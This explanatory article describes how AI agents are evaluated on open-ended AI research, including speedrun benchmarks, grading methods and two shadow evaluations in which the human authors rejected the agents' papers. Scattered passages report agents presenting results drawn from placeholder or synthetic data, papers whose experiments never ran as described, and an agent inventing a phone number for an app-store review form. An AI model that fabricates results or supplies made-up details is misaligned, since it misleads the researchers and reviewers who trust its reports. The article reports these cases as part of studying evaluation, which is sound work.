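# How AI agents are tested on open-ended AI research, and why they fail

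## What makes a research task open-ended?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code runner and a web browser. Companies and universities now give agents work that AI researchers used to do themselves, from writing training code to producing whole papers. Some of that work ends in a number that a program can check, but much of it does not. A researcher who asks why a model fails, or whether a new method is worth using, has to decide during the work what would count as an answer.

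The difference matters to a dispute about the pace of AI development. Forecasters who expect explosive progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research and so speed up the development of their own successors, which they call recursive self-improvement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that leading companies share this premise. Anthropic published a post titled "When AI Builds Itself" in June 2026, and in July OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers multiple weeks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that most recent work on automated AI research has agents improve a fixed, narrow metric, so it provides little evidence about whether they can do the rest of a researcher's work.

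### Agents, scaffolds and budgets

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To run an experiment, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness. This is the software and standing instructions that give the model tools, memory, a working loop and often subagents, which are other instances of the model that do part of the job. Memory causes the most trouble on long runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to compress older parts of the record, which loses details. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for automated research, kept the rules, the mission and the current plan in separate files for the experiment behind its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It also kept a running log so that a fresh copy of the agent could continue the work after a compression.

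Money, hardware and time limit what an agent can try. Models read and write text in tokens, units of a few characters each, and providers charge by the token, so a token budget is effectively a spending limit. A compute budget covers the experiments, mostly as hours on graphics processors (GPUs). Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 for model calls, separate GPU credit and six days to work.

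For an empirical AI paper, researchers start from a question, form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and write them up. A bad result at any point can send them back several steps. Evaluators often test these stages separately. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of literature synthesis, idea generation, executable experiments, writing and peer review, as well as tests of the whole sequence. It sorts representative works by the strength of the claim each can support, and places most at "task correctness", meaning success under defined inputs and checks. It leaves the top level, scientific contribution, as a direction for future evaluations.

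### The speedrun: every attempt gets a number

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In its best-known form, contestants compete to train a model that starts at 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

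The metric is precise enough to detect very small gains. *Aster* (2026) reports that the AI system Aster lowered the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 by tidying up low-level GPU code. Such gains add up. METR attributes roughly 21-fold of the total 31-fold speedup to changes it classed as shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library.

A separate track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change only the optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the model) and related settings. Agents have set records on this track. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment on the track, the checking procedure left agents little to decide about what counted as evidence. To claim a record, an agent ran a script that trained the model eight times from fixed random starting points. A program the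 agent could not alter then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a threshold strict enough that the chance of passing by luck was about one in a thousand. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600, so an agent that reached 3,000 could tell that it had made measurable progress.

This is a scored task, meaning a program can check the result against a measure fixed in advance. The agent still has to pick ideas and tell a real gain from noise, but its mistakes eventually show up in a measure it did not choose.

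### The detector question: no number until somebody chooses one

The contrasting task concerns tables, such as patient records or bank data. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, is a model trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. Given labelled rows from a real table and new rows without labels, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, with no further training. PFNs do this well, but they rely on the new rows resembling the labelled ones. If a hospital starts seeing different kinds of patients, accuracy can fall unnoticed, because the true labels that would reveal the fall often arrive late or never.

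Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the research question from an unpublished paper by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three co-authors. Nguyen later rejected the paper the agent produced. The agent had to design, justify in theory and test a detector that takes a PFN, a batch of familiar labelled data and a batch of new unlabelled data. The detector should raise an alarm when accuracy on the new batch is materially worse, but not when the data merely look different and accuracy holds. The agent also had to explain why the method works for PFNs in particular, and why the same idea would fail or do worse on a conventional model. The brief left the choice of method to the agent.

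This task is open-ended because it gives a question but no measure of progress, so the agent must also decide what would count as an answer. The human authors' paper, since made public, shows how many decisions that involves.

They had to pick a hypothesis. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, bet on an idea from earlier work on other kinds of model: it is easier to make a model contradict its own predictions on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Their method briefly retrains the last part of the PFN to reduce

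$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters under adjustment and $\beta$ for the weight on the second term. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{anc}}$ is small when the model labels a set of known "anchor" rows correctly, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{eval}}$ is small when it moves away from its own first predictions on the new batch. On familiar data the two aims conflict, because pushing the model off predictions it holds confidently also hurts its answers on the anchor rows, and the anchor loss stays up. On strongly shifted data the two aims barely interfere and the anchor loss drops. So the authors repeat the procedure on 50 familiar batches, record the anchor loss each time, and raise the alarm when a new batch yields a value in the lowest 5% of that record. A researcher could have started from many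 other signals inside the model, and no leaderboard ranked them.

Interpreting the evidence required a judgment about how large a fall in accuracy counts as harm. The paper sets the threshold at about 4.8 percentage points, using a statistical bound that depends on sample size. That choice is defensible, but a different one could change the results. Seven of the 14 datasets fall on each side of the threshold, and two of the "benign" ones are just under it, with falls of 4.4 points (Bank Marketing) and 4.5 points (CelebA, a set of face images). With a threshold of four points, both would count as harmful. The detector's near-constant false alarms on Bank Marketing would become correct warnings, and its lack of warnings on CelebA, with one of the two PFNs tested, would become a failure to detect harm.

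The researchers also had to decide what to keep when something did not work. They proved that their signal separates familiar from shifted data under a certain condition, then found that the condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. They could have dropped the theorem or the method, but they chose to restrict the formal claim to extreme shifts and measure the mechanism behind the proof directly. They found that mechanism on nine of the ten benchmarks.

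Nguyen and colleagues also had to judge when the work was good enough, because they had no target value to reach. Their finished detector catches only 71% of the harmful batches on a heart-disease dataset and raises false alarms almost every time on two of the benign ones. They claim the best trade-off among the methods they compared and list the failures, which seems a reasonable place to stop.

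### Why small improvements against a score cannot make these choices

Agents usually work on scored tasks by hill-climbing. They change something, run it, keep the change if the score improves, undo it if not, and repeat. This can be very productive. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents set up by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, ran 700 experiments in two days. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot use hill-climbing to come up with a set of hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize that an approach has failed.

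Part of the reason is that a score can rank candidate answers only after someone has decided what to measure. An agent choosing the measure by hill-climbing would need another score to rank possible measures, and someone would have to choose that score too.

The detector question shows what goes wrong if the agent takes the first number to hand. Suppose it counts only how often a detector catches harmful shifts. Three established methods then look excellent, with catch rates of at least 95% on most of the harmful datasets. They get there by alarming at nearly everything: on most of the benign datasets they correctly stay silent at most 10% of the time. An agent climbing on the catch rate would head straight for a detector that always fires, and its score would keep rising as it went. (The brief did warn against false alarms, so the agent did not have to discover that trap alone.)

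It is also hard to decide when to give up on an approach. A hill-climber drops a change when the score gets worse, but the first rough version of a new approach will often do worse than an old one after days of tuning. A poor result may also reflect a bug or too little data. Even on the speedrun, Prime Intellect saw weaker models discard whole families of methods after a single trial. Another contestant's better record can expose that mistake on the speedrun, but the detector question has no such record to show that an agent dropped a promising idea too early.

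Whether a research task is open-ended depends on what the agent receives at the start, so the same subject can stop being open-ended. Nguyen and colleagues have published their datasets, threshold and results, so anyone can now give an agent the scored task of beating those figures. Without such measures, an agent could still send its drafts to an AI reviewer and revise them to raise the grade. That helps only as far as the grade tracks the quality of the research, and Kim and colleagues (2026) caution in *Into the Unknown* that a paper can read as sound even when its experiments never ran as described.

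### Degrees of open-endedness

The least open-ended tasks fix both the method and how the result is measured. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns 19 past speedrun records into such tasks. The agent gets the training script of the previous record. In some versions, it also gets a description of the improvement that beat that record and has to reproduce it. In the others, it has to find an improvement itself.

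That is already the next degree of open-endedness, where the agent chooses the method but the measure is fixed. The speedrun proper belongs here, and so does ResearchGym, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey of earlier experiments. In ResearchGym, agents develop new methods for the problems of five recent papers. They get the data, the baselines and the test code, but don't see the original methods. Freedom of method also varies. For example, the speedrun's optimizer track forbids changes to the model's architecture that the main contest allows.

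The detector question is more open-ended because the agent chooses both the method and the measure. It still specifies a lot, including the type of model and what information the detector may use.

In the most open-ended tasks, the agent also chooses the research question. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of errors in agent-written papers, describes the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which the agent receives a recent scientific paper and must find a direction for a follow-up, run the experiments and submit its own paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent started with even less, an instruction document with one or two sentences that set the research area. Changing those sentences changed the kind of research it produced, so humans still had some influence. This much freedom makes failures harder to explain. Kim and colleagues point out that when an agent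 picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution, or both.

### Difficulty and length are separate matters

A task can be hard without being open-ended. A mathematician may take years to find a proof, but a computer can check it line by line if it is written in a formal language. Some programming tasks are similar. SciCode, a 2024 benchmark of scientific coding problems, provides numerical tests and breaks each problem into steps. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from that year, solved only 4.6% of the full problems in the standard setting, according to Zhang and colleagues.

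A task can also be long without being open-ended. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an experiment in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The work involves many stages besides writing code, such as signing the app, but it clearly ends once the app is in the store. The speedrun is another example. Prime Intellect let some of its agents spend up to eight days trying to lower the step count, two days longer than the agent had for the detector question.

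## How can research be graded without an answer key?

No program can check whether an agent's paper on the detector question is any good. Evaluators have tried five methods of judging such papers, which differ in who decides what good research looks like and whether they decide before or after reading the agent's work.

### A measure inherited from a published paper

The simplest method is to grade the agent against a published paper. The paper comes with datasets, a metric and a result, so evaluators can hide its method, give the agent everything else and compare the two results, as ResearchGym does. Evaluators can also ask the agent to reproduce the paper. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) describes PaperBench, where agents had to rebuild the code and experiments of 20 machine-learning papers from 2024. The best agent at launch scored 21.0%,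 compared with 41.4% for a PhD-level human baseline given 48 hours.

Some tasks test whether an agent can reach a known standard. Once such a task exists, scoring another agent takes little more work than running it, but building the task can take a lot of work. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 items that a grader can mark separately, and its developers worked with the papers' original authors to do this.

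The method cannot test how well an agent would make decisions that are already settled in the paper. An agent trying to beat the published detector on its own benchmarks would use the paper's threshold for a harmful fall in accuracy, and would get no credit for a good argument that the threshold should be lower. Abram points out a worse problem with replication, which is that published papers contain errors, and an agent that finds one and gets the right result is marked as failing. An agent that knows the expected result of a derivation can also write a convincing chain of steps without deriving anything.

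Leakage is another problem, because the answer may be in the model's training data or on the web. Blocking the paper doesn't help much if lecture slides, Reddit posts and transcripts of talks contain the result. Evaluators can limit the test to very recent papers, but Abram notes that scores may then change from month to month only because the papers are different.

### A language model with a rubric

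If the papers have no metric in common, another language model can grade them against a written list of criteria. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an early example, tested agents on generating ideas, running experiments and writing papers, using 201 research topics from workshops at three large machine-learning conferences. Its grader, MLR-Judge, was a pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each scored a finished paper for clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality, and the final grade was the average of the two models' scores.

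To check the judge, Chen and colleagues recruited ten experienced conference reviewers and had two of them grade each paper with the same rubric. They then compared the gap between the judge's scores and a human's with the gap between two humans' scores. The first gap should be clearly larger if the judge is a poor substitute for a human reviewer, but they found no statistically significant difference on any of the five criteria. This is limited evidence for the judge, because a small test can easily miss a real difference, and matching reviewers who often disagree with each other doesn't take much skill.

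The two models also disagreed. When they graded experiments run by a coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave significantly higher scores than Gemini. It may have favoured its own work, or it may grade leniently in general.

MLR-Judge had access to the agent's code and execution logs, which gave it one clear advantage over the human reviewers, who mostly read the paper. In 8 of 10 tasks, it found that the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The human reviewers caught some of these cases from implausible numbers, such as a random baseline that scored 0.65 when it should have been close to 0.5, but missed others.

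A model can be good at checking whether an experiment took place, but it is much less clear whether it can judge the value of the research, and most of the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares three models' ratings of research ideas with 25,139 expert ratings. No model's correlation with the experts exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the models rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, compared with experts, models that review papers concentrate on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty.

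Models seem to grade finished papers better than ideas. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three models reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and all three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. But they used a narrower range of the scale than human reviewers did, and two of them gave comparatively low ratings to the papers the conference had picked for talks. Such a grader could filter out bad work but fail to recognize an excellent result.

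Using a model as a judge may be riskiest when it compares human with machine writing. The experts in *LitReview Arena* (2026) ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen model judging overall usefulness rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490 on the Elo scale used in chess. The same model was moderately good at checking whether a review covered the expected papers.

Some of the poor agreement between models and experts may come from disagreement among the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of research reports written by agents. Two people who read the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The model judge, GPT-5.5, was no further from the consensus than a typical person, though the test used only ten pairs.

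A model judge needs testing on good papers as well as bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft. Human experts also rejected both final papers. The AI reviewer's rejections may therefore have been correct, or it may reject everything.

### Blind peer review

Developers have also sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers who don't know the author decide whether a paper is good enough to publish. This holds the agent to the same standard as human researchers. But how much one acceptance shows depends on how often a second committee would have made the same decision, which NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has measured twice.

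In 2014, the programme chairs of the NeurIPS conference split the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The overall disagreement rate is lower because both committees rejected most submissions.

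Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to individual reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j},$$

where $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for personal opinion. Conference chairs can correct for generosity. After that correction, shared quality accounts for $1.28/(1.28+1.27)$, or about half, of the variation in scores. The other half is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

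In 2021, each committee had about a 23% chance of accepting a randomly chosen submission. If one committee accepted it, the chance that the other would too was about 49%, and if one rejected it, the chance was about 15%. An acceptance is therefore real evidence, but the same paper would have only about an even chance of getting in again. A single acceptance is weaker evidence if the developer submitted many papers, because five different papers that each have a 15% chance will produce at least one acceptance more often than not.

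NeurIPS committees also disagreed about which papers deserved a more prestigious acceptance. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. Review scores correlated significantly with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones, so Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. If that still holds, a clear rejection of an agent's paper is more informative than an acceptance.

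These numbers make the process look slightly worse than it was, since many of the disputed papers were borderline. If a near miss and a bare pass count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement falls to 16.0%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public ICLR scores to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. It estimated disagreement of 20–25%, with no robust trend up or down. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than an experiment, and the model somewhat overstated consistency when Huang compared it with the 2021 result.

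Peer reviewers are also unlikely to notice that an experiment never ran. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. Review costs the agent's developer almost nothing, but it takes up a lot of other researchers' unpaid time. In 2021, more than 9,000 unpaid committee members handled 9,122 submissions.

### Why grading proposals misleads

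If reviewers could grade research ideas before anyone carried them out, it would save a lot of work. In an earlier study that graded ideas at this stage, experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether that advantage remained after the ideas were carried out.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within a topic the researcher had chosen. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers didn't know the source. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores,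 on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows:

| | Model ideas: proposal | Model ideas: carried out | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but this difference is not statistically significant if each project counts once. So the study shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

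The reviewers' comments explain much of the drop. People who grade a proposal often have to assume the method will work, and several said so. Once they had results, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which they had mostly overlooked in the proposals.

Reviewers also gave some model proposals credit for work that nobody ended up doing. One proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate its outputs, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic grader instead. This happened with six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones, but leaving out those six didn't change the result.

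All of the ideas concerned ways to prompt language models, and the agent that wrote them is now old, so the study is weak evidence about current models. I still expect the grading problem to carry over, because a proposal contains no results, whoever writes it. But testing an idea properly is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project, plus computing costs and $50 for each review.

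### Conditions that a scientist writes in advance

Evaluators can also ask experts beforehand what a good paper would have to achieve. *Into the Unknown* does this for follow-ups to recent scientific papers. Domain scientists set the conditions, the evaluators turn them into a rubric, and a model checks each submission against it.

*Beyond fabrication* describes the rubric as a tree of yes-or-no items in three stages. The first stage covers integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs. The second covers whether the submission is complete, and the third whether it meets the standard a scientist in the field would expect. GPT-6 Astra grades every item, gives a written reason and points to the evidence. It grades each submission four times, and the benchmark combines the verdicts into one.

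This method relies less on the model's judgment than MLR-Judge does. The model only checks whether a paper meets a condition that an expert considered important, instead of rating the paper's significance from 1 to 10. The method also saves expert time, because the scientists are needed only once per task. Otherwise, they would have had to write 540 reviews to cover 135 submissions in four rounds of grading.

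The weakness is that the scientist has to anticipate what matters. An agent could fail despite finding a better direction than the scientist had in mind, or pass with a dull paper that meets every condition. A longer list is also stricter, because a submission must satisfy every counted item to pass a stage. If a stage has 20 independent items and a paper has a 95% chance of passing each, it has only a 36% chance of passing the stage.

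*Into the Unknown* includes a check on this. Researchers who wrote the original papers each read three AI-written follow-ups in random order, without knowing which agent had written which. They raised 41 criticisms about the follow-up direction, which the rubric is meant to capture, 133 about major weaknesses, and 73 about scientific quality and impact. The rubric may well catch some of the other criticisms too, but experts evidently find a lot to object to when they read a finished paper.

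### The authors of an unpublished paper

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who already knew the question in depth. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The authors write the brief without hinting at a promising approach, help set the budget, and review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They rejected the agent's paper in both tests so far.

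The agent can't look up the answer, because it isn't public yet. The graders have also spent months on the same problem, so they know which approaches are obvious and which comparisons a serious paper needs. By contrast, the reviewers whom Si and colleagues hired spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review.

The authors may be biased as reviewers, because they know that an AI wrote the paper and may mark down an approach that differs from the one they used to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the papers were too poor for it to matter. They have released the reviews so that others can check. A blind review would need papers by other human teams on the same unpublished question, and such papers will rarely exist.

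Shadow evaluations are also slow and expensive. The experts needed days for the review, on top of the agent's six days and its budget. Evaluators also need a steady supply of new questions, because once a paper is out, later agents can find the answer online.

### The case for a few runs, read closely

Shadow evaluations are a kind of open-world evaluation, a term from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who ran the iPhone app experiment. Open-world evaluations give agents long, messy, realistic tasks, and people study a few runs in detail instead of averaging a score over hundreds. The tasks would typically take a person days or weeks, and people may step in when an agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. No single feature decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world, so even a run inside a closed test environment can qualify.

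The argument for one-off experiments is that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what agents can do. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a high score may not carry over to real work. A capable agent can also fail a benchmark because it hits a CAPTCHA or runs out of a small budget. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents built a C compiler, and nobody can afford to repeat that across hundreds of tasks. But if the aim is an early warning of what agents may soon do routinely, one well-funded attempt can be more useful than a low average score.

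Close reading also reveals problems that don't appear in a final score. In the iPhone app experiment, Apple approved the app, which most benchmarks would count as a success. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

The main drawback is the small sample size. Kapoor and colleagues concede that such evaluations cannot rank models, since one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. The evaluations are also better at showing that agents can do something than that they can't. One success proves that an agent can publish an app, but two rejected papers are much weaker evidence of inability, because an agent that could answer half of all such research questions would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. Kirgis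 and colleagues therefore rely on the reviews and logs, which show how the agents failed, and on a repeat of one test with a different model and scaffold.

Another drawback is that the people who run the test have a lot of discretion. They choose the question, design the scaffold and decide which parts of a huge log matter. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and that they may have noticed failures that fit this view more readily than others. Before the runs, they collected predictions from twelve collaborators with a range of views, and afterwards they published most of the material. This lets a sceptical reader see where they used their discretion, but doesn't remove it.

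### The five methods compared

| Method | What it measures | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure from a published paper | Whether the agent can match or beat a known result | The choice of question and measure; valid corrections to the paper; leaked answers | Little per run; building detailed tasks takes expert work |
| Language model with a rubric | Whether the work meets general criteria and, with access to logs, whether the experiments ran | Novelty and outstanding quality; some judges strongly prefer machine writing | Little per paper, plus human reviews to check the judge |
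| Blind peer review | Whether one committee thinks the paper meets the conference's bar | Whether another committee would agree; often, errors in code and data | Almost nothing for the developer; many hours of unpaid work for reviewers |
| Conditions from a domain scientist | Whether the work does what an expert asked for in advance | Strengths and flaws that the expert did not foresee | Expert time once per task, then model calls |
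| Authors of an unpublished paper | Whether people who know the question well see real progress on it | How often agents succeed across many questions; the graders are not blind | Days of scarce expert time, a large agent budget and a new question once the paper is public |

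## What happened when agents took on two unpublished research questions?

Kirgis and colleagues published their two shadow evaluations in July 2026 and revised the paper in August. They took both questions from papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One was the detector question, and the other, about the personas of language models, came from a group that included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. In both runs the agent did nearly all of the engineering, but the human authors rejected its paper.

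### The persona question

A persona here is a stable pattern in a model's behaviour, such as a formal tone or a tendency to be cautious. Personas matter for safety because they can affect whether a model cheats on its training tasks or takes actions nobody approved. Developers can change a persona with a prompt, which is unreliable, or by retraining the model, which is expensive. They can also use activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the intermediate values (activations) the model computes as it processes text.

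Africa and his co-authors asked for a method that changes the model's weights (its parameters) instead. Suppose a developer takes a model with weights $\theta_0$ and trains it a little further on cheerful text, which gives it new weights $\theta_{\text{cheerful}}$. The difference

$$\Delta_{\text{cheerful}} = \theta_{\text{cheerful}} - \theta_0$$

is a direction in the space of possible weights. The developer can add half of it to the original model for a slightly more cheerful persona, or add the direction for a second trait as well. This is much more useful if the traits are independent, so that extra cheerfulness doesn't also make the model less cautious. The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits through the weights and evidence on whether the traits were independent and could be combined. It also had to test whether they affected at least one behaviour that it hadn't directly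 trained for.

The detector brief gave the agent more information. It listed four properties of PFNs that detectors designed for other models don't use. One was that a user can calculate how changes to the decoder, the last part of the network, would alter the predictions. The human authors' method depends on this property. Kirgis and colleagues say that the authors avoided hinting at promising paths, but listing this property comes close to a hint and, if anything, made the agent's task easier.

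### Resources and rules

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, at its "extra-high" reasoning setting. The scaffold was OpenClaw, which the team chose because it works with models from different companies. Besides the $3,000 for model calls, each agent had full control of a Linux machine in Amazon's cloud, access to the open web, an email account and credit for renting GPUs. It could check its remaining money and time at any point. The human authors helped set these budgets at a level they considered sufficient for one research question from their paper.

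Agents settled on an approach too quickly in pilot runs, which the team never sent out for expert review. The team therefore told the agents not to start writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

The agents could also get criticism of their drafts from four AI reviewers. One was a subagent that acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The other three were outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. The Stanford and CMU tools are free, and the team gave each agent one refine.ink review, worth $60.

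The original deadline was 120 hours. The team later extended it by 24 hours, for a total of six days. The extension was one of three human interventions.

### The persona run

The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two methods. It stopped exploring after five hours.

The agent set out to show that traits carry over to behaviours it had not trained. An early test found no such effect, so it dropped the claim and used its GPU time to test the negative result further. It showed that the result held on Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, where each repetition took about seven GPU-hours, and on Llama-3.

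The AI referee gave the first draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments the referee demanded. It then used three A100 GPUs to test a rival steering method with the same training budget. The result overturned its paper's main claim, and the agent in effect conceded in the final version that changing the weights was no better than steering the activations when both methods had the same capacity.

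The agent reported that it had finished, although its own referee still rated the paper below "weak accept". After the team extended the deadline, the agent tested a new method for nine hours on three A100s. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded this and stopped, having spent $1,130 of its $3,000 budget, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

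### The detector run

The detector agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. The signals it tested included the PFN's attention to the labelled rows and its gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the output. The agent then decided to argue that no such detector could exist and stuck with that plan until the end.

Much of the remaining work was competent. The agent worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and fixed them. When a replication on a second tabular model seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But all ten rounds of review and revision ended in a "weak reject". The agent finished 3.5 hours before the original deadline and got the extension with 63 minutes left. It submitted its last draft two hours before the new deadline, with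 59% of its token budget unused.

The paper made two negative claims. The first was that a detector cannot pick up concept shift, in which the rows look the same as before but the correct labels have changed. The agent simulated this by moving every label to the next class. The claim is true but nearly trivial, because a detector that uses only unlabelled rows cannot pick up a change in the labels alone.

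The second claim was that when the rows themselves change, signals from inside a PFN are no more useful than methods that work on any model. That would have been an important result, but the agent had tested only a few signals.

The paper also proposed a detector that used only the model's output predictions. It beat two published detectors, Detectron and D3M, on synthetic shifts. Its AUROC was 0.76 on those shifts but only 0.60 on real ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful batch above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The goal was a method that works because of how PFNs are built, so even a much better score would not have answered the research question.

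### Why the authors rejected both papers

Africa reviewed the persona paper, and Viet Nguyen reviewed the detector paper. They used a form modelled on the NeurIPS review form, where 1 is the lowest score.

| | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
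| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Africa couldn't see what problem the persona paper solved, since its headline result gave no reason to prefer weights to activations. He also objected that the agent had picked five traits to measure (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason. The results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary. After training a model on cheerful text, for example, it would count cheerful words, which could make the method look more effective than it was. The training texts were small sets that the agent had written itself or generated with a model, and Africa thought they largely explained why the agent had failed to produce harmful behaviour in its tests.

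Nguyen's main objection was that the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal inside a PFN could help. He called this "proof by example". His own detector is a counterexample because it uses a signal from inside the PFN. Nguyen also thought the agent's alternative detector copied earlier work, but he couldn't tell which work because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. The agent had also written its own version of D3M for the comparison, although the original code was public.

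Both reviewers complained about the writing. Africa found that the persona paper's many qualifications often hid what the agent had done. Nguyen said that readers would struggle to separate the important points from engineering details. The papers also ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review because it allows only nine. The persona paper cited 16 works, compared with 52 in the human authors' paper, and the detector paper cited 36, compared with 69.

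The reviewers did find some value in the work. Africa was interested in a result about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it behave badly in general. When the agent trained models only on the style of such answers, the bad behaviour did not spread. Africa called this significant, but only because it went against what researchers in that area would expect. Nguyen said his own experience confirmed that the signals the agent had tried don't work. He also praised how openly the paper stated its limitations.

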